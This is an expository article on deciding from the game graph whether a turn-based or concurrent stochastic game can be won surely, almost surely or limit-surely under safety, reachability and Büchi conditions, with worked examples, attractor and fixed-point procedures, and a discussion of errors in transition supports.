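# Deciding from the game graph whether a stochastic game can be won with probability one: safety, reachability and Büchi conditions

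## Stochastic games and three grades of certain winning

In a stochastic game, two players move from state to state in rounds. In each round the players choose moves, and their moves and chance together determine the next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and it has uses in economics, evolutionary biology and computer science. Computer scientists mostly use it to check designs. Player 1 stands for the system under design, such as a controller or a network protocol, and player 2 stands for the system's surroundings, which might do anything. Chance covers events with known odds, such as a lost message or a coin that the protocol tosses. The designer wants a strategy for player 1 that works no matter what player 2 does.

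A system is often considered to work if it meets its goal with probability one. In a finite game whose current state both players can see, whether the system has a strategy that achieves this depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. A graph search can therefore settle the question. The search takes time at most quadratic in the size of the game when the goal is to avoid a bad set, reach a target or visit a target infinitely often.

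### States, moves and strategies

De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, define a finite stochastic game by the following parts:

- a finite set S of states;
- for every state s, a non-empty finite set of moves for player 1 and another for player 2;
- a transition function p, which assigns to every state s and every pair of moves a, b a probability distribution p(s, a, b) over the next state.

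In state s the players choose moves a and b simultaneously and independently, and the game goes to state t with probability p(s, a, b)(t). The support of p(s, a, b) is the set of next states with positive probability. A play is an infinite sequence of states in which each state after the first lies in the support of some pair of moves at the state before it. Games that stop also fit this definition if each final state is made absorbing, meaning that its only transition is back to itself.

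A courier at a depot wants to get home. Each morning the courier, as player 1, takes either the road or the ferry. The road leads home with probability 0.9 and to an absorbing breakdown state with probability 0.1. The ferry sails and brings the courier home with probability 0.3. With probability 0.7 it stays in port, and the courier is at the depot again the next morning. Player 2 has only one move in each state and so has no influence. At the depot, the support of "road" is {home, breakdown} and the support of "ferry" is {home, depot}.

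A strategy is a rule that assigns to every history (the finite sequence of states so far) a probability distribution over the player's available moves. A strategy is deterministic if it always puts probability one on a single move, and randomised otherwise. It is memoryless if the distribution depends only on the current state. The courier's options show the differences:

- "Always take the road" is memoryless and deterministic, and brings the courier home with probability 0.9.
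- "Toss a fair coin every morning to choose" is memoryless and randomised. Each morning ends at home with probability 0.6, in a breakdown with probability 0.05 and at the depot otherwise, so the courier gets home with probability 0.6/0.65, about 0.92.
- "Take the ferry for three mornings, then the road" depends on the history. The courier is still at the depot after three mornings with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and then risks a breakdown, so the chance of getting home is 1 − 0.0343, about 0.966.
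- "Always take the ferry" is memoryless and deterministic, and brings the courier home with probability one.

De Alfaro and Henzinger's work also uses strategies between these extremes. A finite-memory strategy stores a bounded number of bits about the past, and a counting strategy depends only on the current state and the number of rounds so far. Memoryless deterministic strategies, the simplest class, matter most in practice. A finite game has finitely many of them (the courier has two), and each can be written as a table with one move per state.

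Once both players have fixed their strategies, the game becomes an ordinary random process, and events such as "the play reaches home" have definite probabilities.

### Turn-based games and decision processes as special cases

The definition above describes a concurrent game, in which both players choose at the same time without seeing the other's choice. Restricting the players' choices gives simpler models. If neither player ever has more than one move, the game is a Markov chain, in which only chance determines the next state. If only one player ever has more than one move, it is a Markov decision process, like the courier's problem. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to player 1, player 2 or chance, and its owner alone chooses the next state.

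Suppose a rival can hire the ferry for the day. If the rival decides first and the courier sees the result before setting out, the game is turn-based. If both must decide at dawn, without seeing each other's choice, it is concurrent.

De Alfaro and colleagues instead define turn-based games as those in which at most one player has several moves in each state, and a move may have a random outcome. Adding a state for each move with a random outcome converts their version into the version with chance states. "Take the road" then leads to a state "on the road", where chance picks home or breakdown. The added states must lie outside any target and inside any set that player 1 must not leave, so that they do not affect who wins. Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, count chance as half a player, hence the names "2½-player games" for turn-based stochastic games and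 "1½-player games" for Markov decision processes.

### Safety, reachability and Büchi conditions

A winning condition is a set Φ of plays. Player 1 wins a play if it is in Φ, and otherwise player 2 wins.

A **safety condition**, such as a lift never moving with its doors open, holds if the play never leaves a set F of safe states. A **reachability condition**, such as a parcel arriving, holds if the play enters a target set R at least once. A **Büchi condition**, such as a pedestrian light always turning green again, holds if the play visits a target set B infinitely often, though the gaps between visits may be long and may grow. The name comes from Büchi automata, machines that accept an infinite input if they can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it.

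In a safety game, player 1 tries to stay in F while player 2 tries to reach the states outside F, so safety for one player is reachability for the other. The Büchi condition is the most general of the three. A reachability condition becomes a Büchi condition if we make the target states absorbing, because a play that enters the target then stays there. A safety condition becomes a Büchi condition with target F if we make the unsafe states absorbing, because a play that leaves F then never returns and so visits F only finitely often. A procedure for Büchi conditions would therefore answer all three questions, but the procedures for safety and reachability are faster, and the Büchi procedure is built from them.

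### Surely, almost surely, limit-surely

Let Φ be a condition, s a starting state, and π₁ and π₂ strategies of players 1 and 2. Pr(Φ) is the probability that the play from s satisfies Φ when the players use π₁ and π₂.

- Player 1 wins **surely** from s if there is a π₁ such that for all π₂ every possible play satisfies Φ.
- Player 1 wins **almost surely** from s if there is a π₁ such that for all π₂, Pr(Φ) = 1.
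- Player 1 wins **limit-surely** from s if for every ε > 0 there is a π₁ such that for all π₂, Pr(Φ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Because "there is a π₁" comes before "for all π₂", player 1's strategy must succeed even against an opponent who knows it in full. In a concurrent game, this opponent knows the probability of each of player 1's moves but not which move player 1 will draw in the current round. Randomising helps player 1 only because it hides this move, since player 2 can prepare an answer to every move of a deterministic strategy.

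Sure winning implies almost-sure winning, which implies limit-sure winning. Suppose π₁ wins surely. A play that is not possible takes a step of probability zero after some finite history. There are only countably many finite histories, and countably many events of probability zero together have probability zero, so the possible plays have total probability one. They all satisfy Φ, so Pr(Φ) = 1. Now suppose π₁ wins almost surely. Then π₁ wins with probability at least 1 − ε for every ε > 0, so player 1 wins limit-surely.

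The converse of the first implication is false. Suppose we toss a fair coin until heads appears. The play "tails, tails, tails, ..." is possible, because each toss lands tails with probability one half, so heads does not appear surely. But ten tails in a row have probability 1/1,024, twenty have probability less than one in a million, and an endless run has probability zero, so heads appears almost surely. The coin need not be fair. If heads has probability 1/100, a thousand tails in a row have probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.00004, and an endless run again has probability zero. McIver and Morgan use a coin-flipping program of this kind to illustrate that such "almost-certain" events do not depend on the precise probabilities. The same argument applies to the courier who always takes the ferry, with 0.3 in place of one half.

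People often say "sure" or "certain" when they mean "with probability one". Below, "surely" means on every possible play, and "almost surely" means with probability one. The two are equivalent in a game with a fixed number of rounds, because there are finitely many possible plays, each with positive probability, so an event of probability one must contain them all. They can differ only when play can go on for ever. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) deals with strategies that must win one condition surely and another almost surely.

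Winning almost surely differs from winning limit-surely only in concurrent games where player 1 can make the risk of losing as small as desired but can never remove it.

What happens where player 1 cannot win? Plain logic gives only a weak answer: for every π₁ there is some π₂ that defeats it, and a different π₁ may need a different π₂. De Alfaro and Henzinger (2000), in *Concurrent Omega-Regular Games*, proved something stronger, which they call duality. A single strategy of player 2, a spoiling strategy, is enough against all strategies of player 1:

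| Grade | Where player 1 fails to win in this grade, player 2 has one strategy such that, whatever player 1 does, |
|---|---|
| surely | at least one possible play violates Φ |
| almost surely | Φ fails with probability above zero |
| limit-surely | Φ fails with probability at least q, for some fixed q > 0 |

The probability of failure may shrink towards zero as player 1 improves its strategy in the "almost surely" row, but not in the "limit-surely" row.

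De Alfaro and Henzinger also proved that in turn-based games winning almost surely and winning limit-surely coincide, for all the conditions above and many more. If a turn-based game has no chance moves, all three grades coincide. So there are two sets of states to compute for a turn-based game with chance moves, and there may be three for a concurrent game.

### The yes-or-no question and the value

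The value of a state s is the best probability that player 1 can guarantee from there, or come as close to as desired:

v(s) = sup over π₁ of inf over π₂ of Pr(Φ).

The value v(s) is the least upper bound, over all strategies of player 1, of the worst result that player 2 can inflict on each. In finite games it does not matter which player chooses a strategy first. In *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024) call it a central result of the field that sup inf and inf sup agree for a very large class of conditions. Player 2 can therefore keep player 1's result to at most v(s) + ε for every ε > 0.

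The quantitative question is to compute v(s). The qualitative question is whether v(s) equals one and, if so, in which of the three grades player 1 wins. Winning limit-surely means that v(s) equals one. Winning almost surely means, in addition, that a single strategy attains this value.

With the ferry, the courier's value is 1. If the ferry company closes, only the road is left and the value drops to 0.9. Better maintenance that cuts the risk of a breakdown from 0.1 to 0.001 would then raise the value to 0.999, but the answer to the qualitative question stays "no" until a breakdown is impossible. If the ferry stays open but sails with probability 0.01 instead of 0.3, the value is still 1 and the answer is still "yes", although the average wait grows from about three mornings to a hundred. Player 1 therefore cannot infer from a "yes" how long the wait will be.

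De Alfaro and colleagues note that to answer the qualitative question about reachability, it is enough to know whether each transition's probability is zero, one or in between. The game can therefore be replaced with a graph, which also makes the question faster to answer. Their procedures take at most quadratic time, while value iteration, a simple method that approximates the value round by round, may need exponentially many rounds even on turn-based games.

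### From Shapley to the graph algorithms

Shapley's players collect payments as they go, and the game ends with probability one. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call his model the first general dynamic model of a game. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* allowed play to continue forever and gave a convergent algorithm for solving such games. All of this work concerned the size of the payments, so the numbers in the game mattered.

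The graph methods came from people who wanted to check randomised programs. Hart, Sharir and Pnueli (1983), in *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs*, studied several processes that run side by side and may toss coins, under any schedule that is fair but otherwise arbitrary. They gave conditions, which a machine can check, for the processes to reach a set of goal states almost surely. They remarked that their method used only the topology of the transitions and ignored the values of the probabilities. Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, used a model in which chance picks the next state in some states and a scheduler picks it in the others. In the language of games this is a Markov decision process with the scheduler as player 2, and the program is correct if it meets its specification with probability one against every scheduler.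 (Vardi's term "concurrent Markov chain" refers to concurrent programs. Scheduler and chance never choose at the same moment, so it is not a concurrent game.)

Ten years later, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis established the running time of the check in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*. For a program without a scheduler, it is linear in the size of the program and exponential in the length of the specification. With a scheduler, it is quadratic in the size of the program and doubly exponential in the length of the specification. These bounds are more practical than they sound, because programs tend to be long and specifications short. By then, they wrote, it was well known that exact probabilities are unimportant for verification.

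In these models only one side makes choices. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman added a second player at a 1998 conference, where they studied reachability in concurrent games, and published the full proofs in 2007. It takes linear time to compute the states from which player 1 wins surely, and quadratic time to compute those for the other two grades. In 2000 de Alfaro and Henzinger extended the algorithms to Büchi conditions and to all ω-regular conditions, a broad class that covers most specifications of endless behaviour. Until then, they noted, the problem had been open even for turn-based games with chance. They received the Test-of-Time Award of the IEEE Symposium on Logic in Computer Science (LICS) for this work in 2020. The award committee called it "a landmark paper" and pointed to later extensions to games with energy levels and other weights, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Computer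 scientist Luca de Alfaro wins 'test of time' awards* (2020).

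## Turning a stochastic game into a graph with target states

The checks for safety, reachability and Büchi conditions run on the game graph, so the analyst must first extract this graph from the game. For a turn-based game, this takes five steps.

1. List the states. A state must include everything that affects what can happen next. If the ferry sails only on weekdays, "at the depot" has to become seven states, one for each day of the week.
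2. Say who moves in each state. If a player's move has a random outcome, give that outcome a chance state of its own.
3. Replace every distribution by its support. Draw an edge from a chance state to each state that can follow with probability above zero, then delete the numbers. From a player's state, draw one edge for each choice.
4. Mark the target states or, for a safety condition, the unsafe states.
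5. Give every dead end a self-loop, an edge back to itself.

Step 3 keeps all the information needed to answer the qualitative question; the proof comes after the procedures. The graph still shows the three cases that de Alfaro and colleagues distinguish. If a transition's probability is zero, it has no edge. If its probability is one, its edge is the only way out of a chance state, and if its probability is in between, its edge is one of several.

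Step 5 makes every dead end absorbing, but the analyst still has to decide who wins there. A program that finishes its task and stops will fail a Büchi condition unless its final state is a target, because a play that loops forever in a non-target state visits the targets only finitely often.

### An example with eight states

In the following game, player 1 wants to reach g, and x is a trap.

| State | Who moves | Next states |
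|---|---|---|
| a | player 1 | r or c |
| r | chance | g with probability 0.01, a with probability 0.99 |
| c | player 2 | a or x |
| g (target) | player 1 | a, d or h |
| h | player 1 | h or d |
| d | player 1 | q |
| q | chance | g or x, with probability 0.5 each |
| x | chance | x |

From a, player 1 can try r as often as it likes, or go to c, where the outcome depends on player 2. The only edge from the trap x is a self-loop, so it doesn't matter which player owns x. Deleting the probabilities leaves a graph with 8 states and 15 edges. In this graph, r and q look alike because both are chance states with two outgoing edges, although r leads to g with probability 1/100 and q with probability 1/2.

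### Rewards and conditions about the past

Many games have rewards and penalties instead of target states. If the question is whether player 1 can collect a reward at least once, or infinitely often, the states that give rewards become the targets. If player 1 must never incur a penalty, the states that impose one become the unsafe states. The sizes of the rewards and penalties don't affect the answers to these questions.

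Sometimes a reward is attached to a transition rather than a state. Suppose player 1 earns a coin for going from g to a, but nothing for going from g to h. Marking g would also count visits that earn nothing, and marking a would also count arrivals from r and c. We therefore split the edge by putting a new state between g and a, and mark the new state. The example then has 9 states and 16 edges. Bertrand and colleagues split all edges at once, which turns a graph with n states and m edges into one with n + m states and 2m edges.

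De Alfaro and colleagues describe the reverse translation, in which each target state gives a reward of 1 and then leads to an absorbing state that gives a reward of 0. The expected total reward then equals the probability of reaching a target state.

A condition can also depend on the past. Suppose player 1 starts at a and must visit g twice and then h. It should go from g back to a the first time and to h the second time, but a memoryless deterministic strategy must make the same move both times. The best such strategy always goes from g to h and from h to d. It wins with probability 0.5 because it has to get past q between the two visits to g.

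Adding the relevant part of the past to the state solves this. Let m be the number of visits to g so far, including the current one, capped at 2. The new states are pairs (s, m), and (s, m) has the same owner as s. An edge from s to t becomes an edge from (s, m) to (t, m′), where m′ = m + 1 if t = g and m < 2, and m′ = m otherwise. The new target is (h, 2). This gives 24 states and 45 edges, and a play from (a, 0) can reach 20 of the states. A memoryless deterministic strategy now wins almost surely. It goes from (g, 1) to (a, 1) and from (g, 2) to (h, 2), and chooses r at every copy of a.

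De Alfaro and Henzinger treat every ω-regular condition in this way. A deterministic automaton reads the play, and its current state serves as the memory. The number of states grows at most by a factor equal to the size of the automaton. In general, the resulting game needs more than one target set. According to Chatterjee and Henzinger's *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, it is enough to give every state a number, called its priority, and let player 1 win if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. The method fails if the memory has to grow without limit, as it does for the condition "at every moment, more visits to r than to c so far", because the difference between the two counts can become arbitrarily large.

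### Errors in the supports

Chatterjee, Joglekar and Shah (2012), in *Average Case Analysis of the Classical Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that qualitative analysis is robust to errors in the transition probabilities. This holds only if the errors do not change the supports, because a wrong edge can change the answer completely. Chatterjee et al. also note that in practice algorithms do the qualitative analysis first and compute probabilities from its result, so a wrong edge can make the quantitative results wrong too.

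The table shows what one wrong edge does to the example. It lists the states from which player 1 can win with probability one.

| Wrong edge | Avoid x for ever | Reach g | Visit g infinitely often |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | a, r, g, h | a, r, g | a, r, g |
| r to g missing | a, r, g, h | g | no state |
| q to x missing | a, r, g, h, d, q | a, r, g, h, d, q | a, r, g, h, d, q |
| r to x added | g, h | g | no state |
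| x to a added | a, r, g, h | all eight | all eight |

To decide whether player 1 can win surely, Chatterjee and Henzinger treat chance as player 2, player 1's opponent. A missing chance edge removes one of the opponent's options, so it can produce only a false "yes", while an added edge can produce only a false "no". The same is true of winning a safety condition almost surely, because any possible step out of the safe set has a probability above zero. For winning a reachability or Büchi condition almost surely, either mistake can produce either wrong answer, because some chance edges help player 1 and others hurt it.

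#### A tiny probability rounded to zero

If we round the probabilities in the example to one decimal place, r leads to g with probability 0.0 and to a with probability 1.0. The target then seems unreachable from a, and the value of a drops from 1 to 0. Chatterjee (2011) proved in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* that such jumps come only from changes in the supports. The values of two games with the same supports approach each other as their probabilities do. If the supports differ, the value can change by 1 however small the error in the probabilities, even in a Markov chain.

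Rounding can also produce a false "yes". Suppose that q led to x with probability only 0.001 and we rounded this to zero. The loop from g through d and q back to g would then look safe. It takes three rounds, while the way back through a and r takes 201 on average, so if player 1 wants to visit g again and again, it would naturally choose the short loop. It would then fall into x with probability one, after a thousand loops on average.

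It is therefore better to round a small positive probability up to some minimum than down to zero. The algorithm in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) assumes the supports are known and keeps every probability within them at 10⁻⁵ or more, so the graph stays the same while the estimates change.

#### A transition never seen in data

Designers often know the supports. Chatterjee argues that a system's state usually consists of many variables and that people typically know which of them a step may change, even if they have to estimate the probabilities. Supports inferred from observation, however, may omit rare transitions.

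If a transition has probability p, the probability of not seeing it in n visits to its chance state is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). For n = 3/p this bound is e⁻³, just under 0.05, so about 3/p visits are enough to see the transition with 95 per cent confidence. For the edge from r to g, that is about 300 visits to r. After 100 visits, the probability of not having seen it is still 37 per cent. A transition with probability one in a million needs about three million visits.

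This calculation needs a lower bound on p. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) assume a known lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition. They argue that this is a light assumption in many realistic cases, such as chemical reactions, where people typically know bounds on the rates. Their algorithm simulates a turn-based game and computes an interval that contains the value of a reachability condition with high probability.

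A loop can look closed because the simulation has not yet found its exit. In the example, the play a, r, a, r, a looks like a closed loop, and an algorithm that accepted it too early would give a the value 0. Ashok and colleagues accept a loop as closed only after sampling each move in it at least ln δ / ln(1 − p_min) times, where δ is the permitted probability of missing an exit. They divide the total permitted error among all transitions, since any of them could be missed. A move can have at most 1/p_min successors, so if p_min is 0.01, the three chance states of the example have at most 300 edges. For 95 per cent confidence in the whole graph, δ is then 0.05/300, and each chance state needs 866 visits instead of 300.

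Ashok and colleagues also tested how much it helps to know the number of successors of each move. With this knowledge, the algorithm can sample until it has seen them all. They ran the algorithm with and without this knowledge for 30 minutes on 16 models. With the number of successors, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on all 16. With p_min alone, the interval was this narrow on only 6, and on 5 it gave no information about the value.

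Without some prior knowledge of this kind, no algorithm can learn near-optimal strategies for reachability from a number of samples fixed in advance, even if there is no opponent, as Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026) recall in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*. In the example, if r leads to g with an unknown probability p, the value of a is 1 for every p above zero and 0 for p = 0, but no fixed number of visits is enough to distinguish zero from a sufficiently small p.

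Asadi and colleagues use a different kind of prior knowledge, a bound on roughly how many steps it takes on average to reach the target. Their algorithms find strategies within ε of the best possible result, using a number of samples polynomial in this bound and the size of the game. This does not settle whether the game can be won with probability one, because values of 1 and 0.9999 can both be within ε of what the algorithms find.

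The data can also miss a move that player 2 could have made but never did. If player 2 always went from c to a in the observed plays, the edge from c to x is missing and c looks safe. This kind of error always favours player 1. Ashok and colleagues therefore assume that they can choose player 2's moves during the simulation or that player 2 plays fairly. Asadi and colleagues make the two players learn together, since an uncooperative player 2 could end every practice play immediately and leave the rest of the game unexplored.

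#### An impossible transition kept "to be safe"

Keeping a doubtful edge is cautious for safety conditions and for winning surely. If we add an edge from r to x, we lose some correct "yes" answers but gain no false ones. For reachability and Büchi conditions won almost surely, keeping a doubtful edge can produce false "yes" answers. Suppose we think a breakdown might repair itself, and add an edge from x to a. Player 1 now seems to win from all eight states, including the trap, because a repair that is possible at every step eventually happens with probability one.

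We can instead let player 2 decide whether the doubtful edge exists. We make x a state of player 2 with edges to two new chance states. The first leads only back to x, and the second leads to x or a. Player 2 always chooses the first, so the answers are again those of the true game. If player 1 has a memoryless strategy that wins almost surely in the enlarged game, it wins whether or not the doubtful edge exists, because player 2 could have made either choice every time.

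The method is not too pessimistic for reachability either. De Alfaro and colleagues proved that if player 1 cannot win a turn-based game almost surely, player 2 has a memoryless deterministic spoiling strategy. Such a strategy always makes the same choice at x, so player 1 also fails in one of the two original graphs. The resulting game is larger, since a state with k doubtful edges may need 2ᵏ new chance states.

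## Checking that a set of states can be avoided for ever

Safety is the easiest of the three conditions to check. We work backwards from the forbidden states and delete every state from which player 2 or chance can bring the play into them, whatever player 1 does. Player 1 can avoid the forbidden states for ever from exactly the states that remain. The checks for reachability and Büchi conditions use this procedure as a subroutine.

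### One round ahead: the operator Pre

For a set U of states, Pre(U) is the set of states from which player 1 can make sure that the next state lies in U. In a turn-based game it contains

- every state of player 1 with at least one edge into U;
- every state of player 2 or chance whose edges all lead into U.

The check treats chance like player 2 because player 1 controls neither. The play may follow an edge however small its probability.

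In the game with eight states, Pre({a, g}) = {r, g}. Both edges of r lead into {a, g}, and player 1 can move from g to a. Although q has an edge to g and c has an edge to a, both are excluded because the play can also go from them to x. State a is excluded because its edges lead to r and c.

If we enlarge U, Pre(U) can only gain states. This property, called monotonicity, is what makes the repeated use of Pre work.

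### Any number of rounds ahead: the attractor

The attractor of player 1 to a target set T grows from T level by level:

A₀ = T, A₁ = A₀ ∪ Pre(A₀), A₂ = A₁ ∪ Pre(A₁), and so on.

From a state in Aₖ, player 1 can enter T within k rounds, whatever player 2 and chance do, by always moving to a lower level. The levels only grow, so in a game with n states and a non-empty target they stop growing after at most n − 1 steps. The last level is the attractor. A state's rank is the first level that contains it.

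The attractor of player 1 to {g} is just {g}, because only r and q have edges to g, and from either state chance can send the play elsewhere.

If we count chance on player 1's side instead, we get the positive attractor, in which a chance state joins as soon as one of its edges leads into the current level. If we start again from {g}, r and q join at level 1, a and d at level 2, and h at level 3, while c and x never join. *Stochastic Window Mean-Payoff Games* (Doyen, Gaba and Guha, 2023) builds the positive attractor from a "positive predecessor" operator, which is Pre with chance counted on player 1's side.

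The positive attractor contains exactly the states from which player 1 can reach the target with positive probability. *The Stochastic Arrival Problem* (Webster, 2022) gives a short proof. From a state in the attractor, player 1 always moves to a lower rank, every edge of player 2 leads to a lower rank, and chance moves to a lower rank with positive probability, so the play has a positive probability of descending to the target. From a state outside the attractor, player 1 and chance have no edge into it, and player 2 always has an edge that stays out, so player 2 can keep the play away from the target for ever.

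The names of these sets differ between papers. *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* (2009) calls the positive attractor simply the "attractor". *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019), which deals with games without chance, uses "positive attractor" for the set of states from which a player can force a visit to the target after a positive number of steps.

### The safety procedure

Let F be the set of allowed states. Start with V₀ = F and repeat

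Vₖ₊₁ = Vₖ ∩ Pre(Vₖ)

until nothing changes. Each round deletes the states from which player 1 cannot be sure of staying in the current set for one more round. With x forbidden, the procedure runs as follows on the game with eight states:

| Round | Deleted | Reason | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | x | forbidden | a, r, c, g, h, d, q |
| 1 | c, q | player 2 can go from c to x, and chance from q to x | a, r, g, h, d |
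| 2 | d | its only edge leads to q | a, r, g, h |
| 3 | none | | a, r, g, h |

State d is not deleted in the first round because its next state, q, is allowed. State d is deleted only after q is. States a, g and h also each have an edge to a deleted state, but player 1 chooses the move in those states and can take another edge.

The deleted states are player 2's positive attractor to the forbidden set, and a state's rank is the round in which it is deleted. Deleting states from F is the same computation as growing this attractor.

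Doyen and colleagues call a set like {a, r, g, h} a trap for player 2: neither player 2 nor chance has an edge out of it, and player 1 always has an edge that stays inside. *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* points out that a trap is a strong notion, while an attractor, as defined there, is a weak one. Player 1 can keep the play in the trap with certainty, but a play from the positive attractor may still escape. For example, the play goes from q to g with probability 1/2, and player 1 is then safe for ever. A trap is also a complete smaller game, because every state keeps at least one edge and chance states keep all of theirs. The game on {a, r, g, h} has 4 states and 6 edges.

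### The answer as a greatest fixed point

When the procedure stops, V = F ∩ Pre(V). Such a set is called a fixed point, since applying the right-hand side leaves it unchanged. In the example, the equation has four solutions: the empty set, {g, h}, {a, r, g} and {a, r, g, h}. Player 1 can stay for ever in any of the non-empty ones, and we want the largest.

The procedure finds the greatest solution because it starts from above. Suppose W is a subset of F in which player 1 can always stay for one more round, so W ⊆ Pre(W). If W is contained in Vₖ, monotonicity gives W ⊆ Pre(W) ⊆ Pre(Vₖ), so W is also contained in Vₖ₊₁. No round deletes a state of W, so the final set contains every such W. If we started from the empty set, we would stop at once with the empty set, which is the least solution. The attractor is the least solution of the equation A = T ∪ Pre(A), so we compute it from below.

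De Alfaro and colleagues define the result as the largest subset V of F with Pre(V) ⊆ V. This must be a slip for V ⊆ Pre(V). In the example, F itself satisfies Pre(F) ⊆ F, so their definition would give F, although player 1 cannot be sure of staying in F from c, q or d. Their algorithm, given above, is correct.

### All safe strategies at once

To read off a strategy, keep every move of player 1 that stays inside V and drop the rest:

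| State | Permitted | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| a | r | c |
| g | a, h | d |
| h | h | d |

Any strategy that uses only permitted moves is safe, because player 1 never leaves V and the other players cannot leave it. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) makes the same observation for games without chance.

Conversely, a strategy for player 1 starting in V is not safe if it might at some point make a dropped move. There is then a possible history after which the play leaves V with probability above zero. Player 2 can make the moves in that history and then follow the ranks down to the forbidden set, which the play enters with probability above zero.

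A strategy is safe from a state in V if and only if it never makes a dropped move, however much memory or randomness it uses. At g, player 1 may always choose a, always choose h, toss a coin to decide each time, or choose a ten times and then h. Player 1 can use this freedom to pursue a second aim, choosing a to return to g again and again or h to make the play settle down.

This freedom is specific to safety. A player who has to reach a target cannot pick just any move that stays in the winning set, because the play might then stay in that set forever without reaching the target. Lists of permitted moves are still useful, though. De Alfaro and colleagues call the operation that computes them Stay, and their procedures for concurrent games restrict player 1 to such lists.

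### Why the three grades coincide

For safety, it makes no difference whether we ask player 1 to win surely, almost surely or limit-surely.

The first two agree because any play that violates a safety condition enters a forbidden state after finitely many steps. Each of those steps has positive probability, so the whole sequence does too, and a strategy that allows even one such play fails with positive probability. A possible play can have probability zero only if it involves infinitely many steps, like a coin that lands tails for ever.

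In a finite game, player 1 cannot win limit-surely from a deleted state either. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability, and take a deleted state of rank k. At each of its own deleted states, player 2 moves to a state of lower rank. Every move by player 1 also lowers the rank, because a state of player 1 is deleted only after all its successors. Chance lowers the rank with probability at least p. The play therefore enters the forbidden set within k steps with probability at least pᵏ, whatever player 1 does. The value of the state is then at most 1 − pᵏ, which is less than 1.

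The bound pᵏ is usually lower than the actual probability that player 1 loses. In the example p is 0.01, so the bound for d is 0.0001, but player 1 loses from d with probability 0.5 because the only chance move on the way to x is at q. From c, player 2 moves straight to x, so player 1 loses with probability one.

The argument needs a finite game. Suppose player 1 first names any positive whole number n, and chance then sends the play to a forbidden state with probability 1/n and to a safe absorbing state otherwise. Player 1 can make the risk as small as desired by naming a large enough n, but can never make it zero, and so wins limit-surely but not almost surely.

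### Simultaneous moves and random spoiling

The procedure also works for concurrent games if we adapt Pre. A state s is in Pre(U) if player 1 has a move a such that, for every move b of player 2, the support of p(s, a, b) lies inside U. Player 1 does not need to randomise, because if a random choice between several moves is certain to keep the play in U, then so is each of these moves by itself. Player 1 also does not need to hide the move, since it keeps the play in U whatever player 2 does.

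In a turn-based game, player 2 can spoil without randomising, by always moving to a lower rank. In the example, this only means moving from c to x. In a concurrent game, player 2 may need to randomise.

A snowball game from de Alfaro and colleagues, with the players' roles swapped, shows why. In each round player 1 stands behind the left or the right window, and player 2 throws a snowball at one of them. If player 2 picks player 1's window, the play enters the forbidden state "hit". Otherwise they play another round. The procedure deletes the starting state immediately, because whichever window player 1 chooses, player 2 has a throw that hits.

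But no deterministic strategy of player 2 works against all strategies of player 1, because for each one player 1 has a strategy of always standing behind the window that player 2 doesn't throw at. If player 2 instead tosses a fair coin before each throw, player 1 is hit with probability one half in every round, wherever it stands, and so is eventually hit almost surely.

In any concurrent safety game, player 2 can spoil by choosing uniformly among all its available moves. At a state that the procedure deletes in round k, for every move of player 1, player 2 has at least one answer that may lead to a state deleted earlier. If player 2 never has more than m moves, it picks that answer with probability at least 1/m, and the play then moves to a state of lower rank with probability at least p. The play therefore enters the forbidden set within k steps with probability at least (p/m)ᵏ. This bound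 is again fixed and positive, so the three grades coincide in concurrent games as well, as de Alfaro and Henzinger state.

Uniform choice is simple but not always the strongest way to spoil. In the turn-based example, if player 2 tosses a coin at c, the play goes to x only half of the time, and player 1 can then stay safe for ever from state a.

### From quadratic to linear time

If we carry out the procedure literally, we recheck all the remaining edges in every round. We may delete only one state per round, so the number of rounds can be close to the number of states. Suppose 1,000 states form a chain in which the first state's only edge leads to a forbidden state and each later state's only edge leads to the state before it. We check 1,000 edges in round 1, 999 in round 2, and so on, for about 500,000 checks in total.

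Most of these checks are wasted, because a state's status can change only when one of its successors is deleted. We can avoid them by giving each state of player 1 a counter for its remaining edges:

1. For each state, list the states that have an edge to it. Set the counter of each state of player 1 to the number of its edges.
2. Delete the forbidden states and put them on a waiting list.
3. Take a state t off the waiting list and go through the remaining states s that have an edge to t. If s belongs to player 2 or chance, delete it. If s belongs to player 1, lower its counter by one and delete it if the counter is now zero. Put each newly deleted state on the waiting list.
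4. Repeat step 3 until the waiting list is empty.

In the example, d starts with counter 1 and g with counter 3. When we take x off the list, we delete c and q. Taking c off lowers only the counter of a. When we take q off, the counter of d falls from 1 to 0, so we delete d and put it on the list. When we take d off, the counter of g falls from 3 to 2, and g stays because player 1 can still go to a or h. The list is now empty. The final counters are 1 for a, 2 for g and 1 for h, which are also the numbers of permitted moves in these states.

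We process each state at most once and follow each edge backwards at most once, so the running time is linear in the number of edges. The chain of 1,000 states now takes about 1,000 steps. The linear bound assumes that changing a counter takes one step, however large its value. Bertrand and colleagues note that on a Turing machine, where longer numbers take longer to change, the time grows by a factor of log n.

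Often the algorithm can do even less work. For games without chance, *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) describes a version whose counters start at zero and count upwards. A state gets a counter only when one of its successors is deleted, so the algorithm never touches the parts of the game that have no edge to a deleted state. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) shows that, for Markov decision processes in which chance is the forcing side, the time is proportional to the number of edges that lead into the attractor, which is 7 of the 15 edges in the example.

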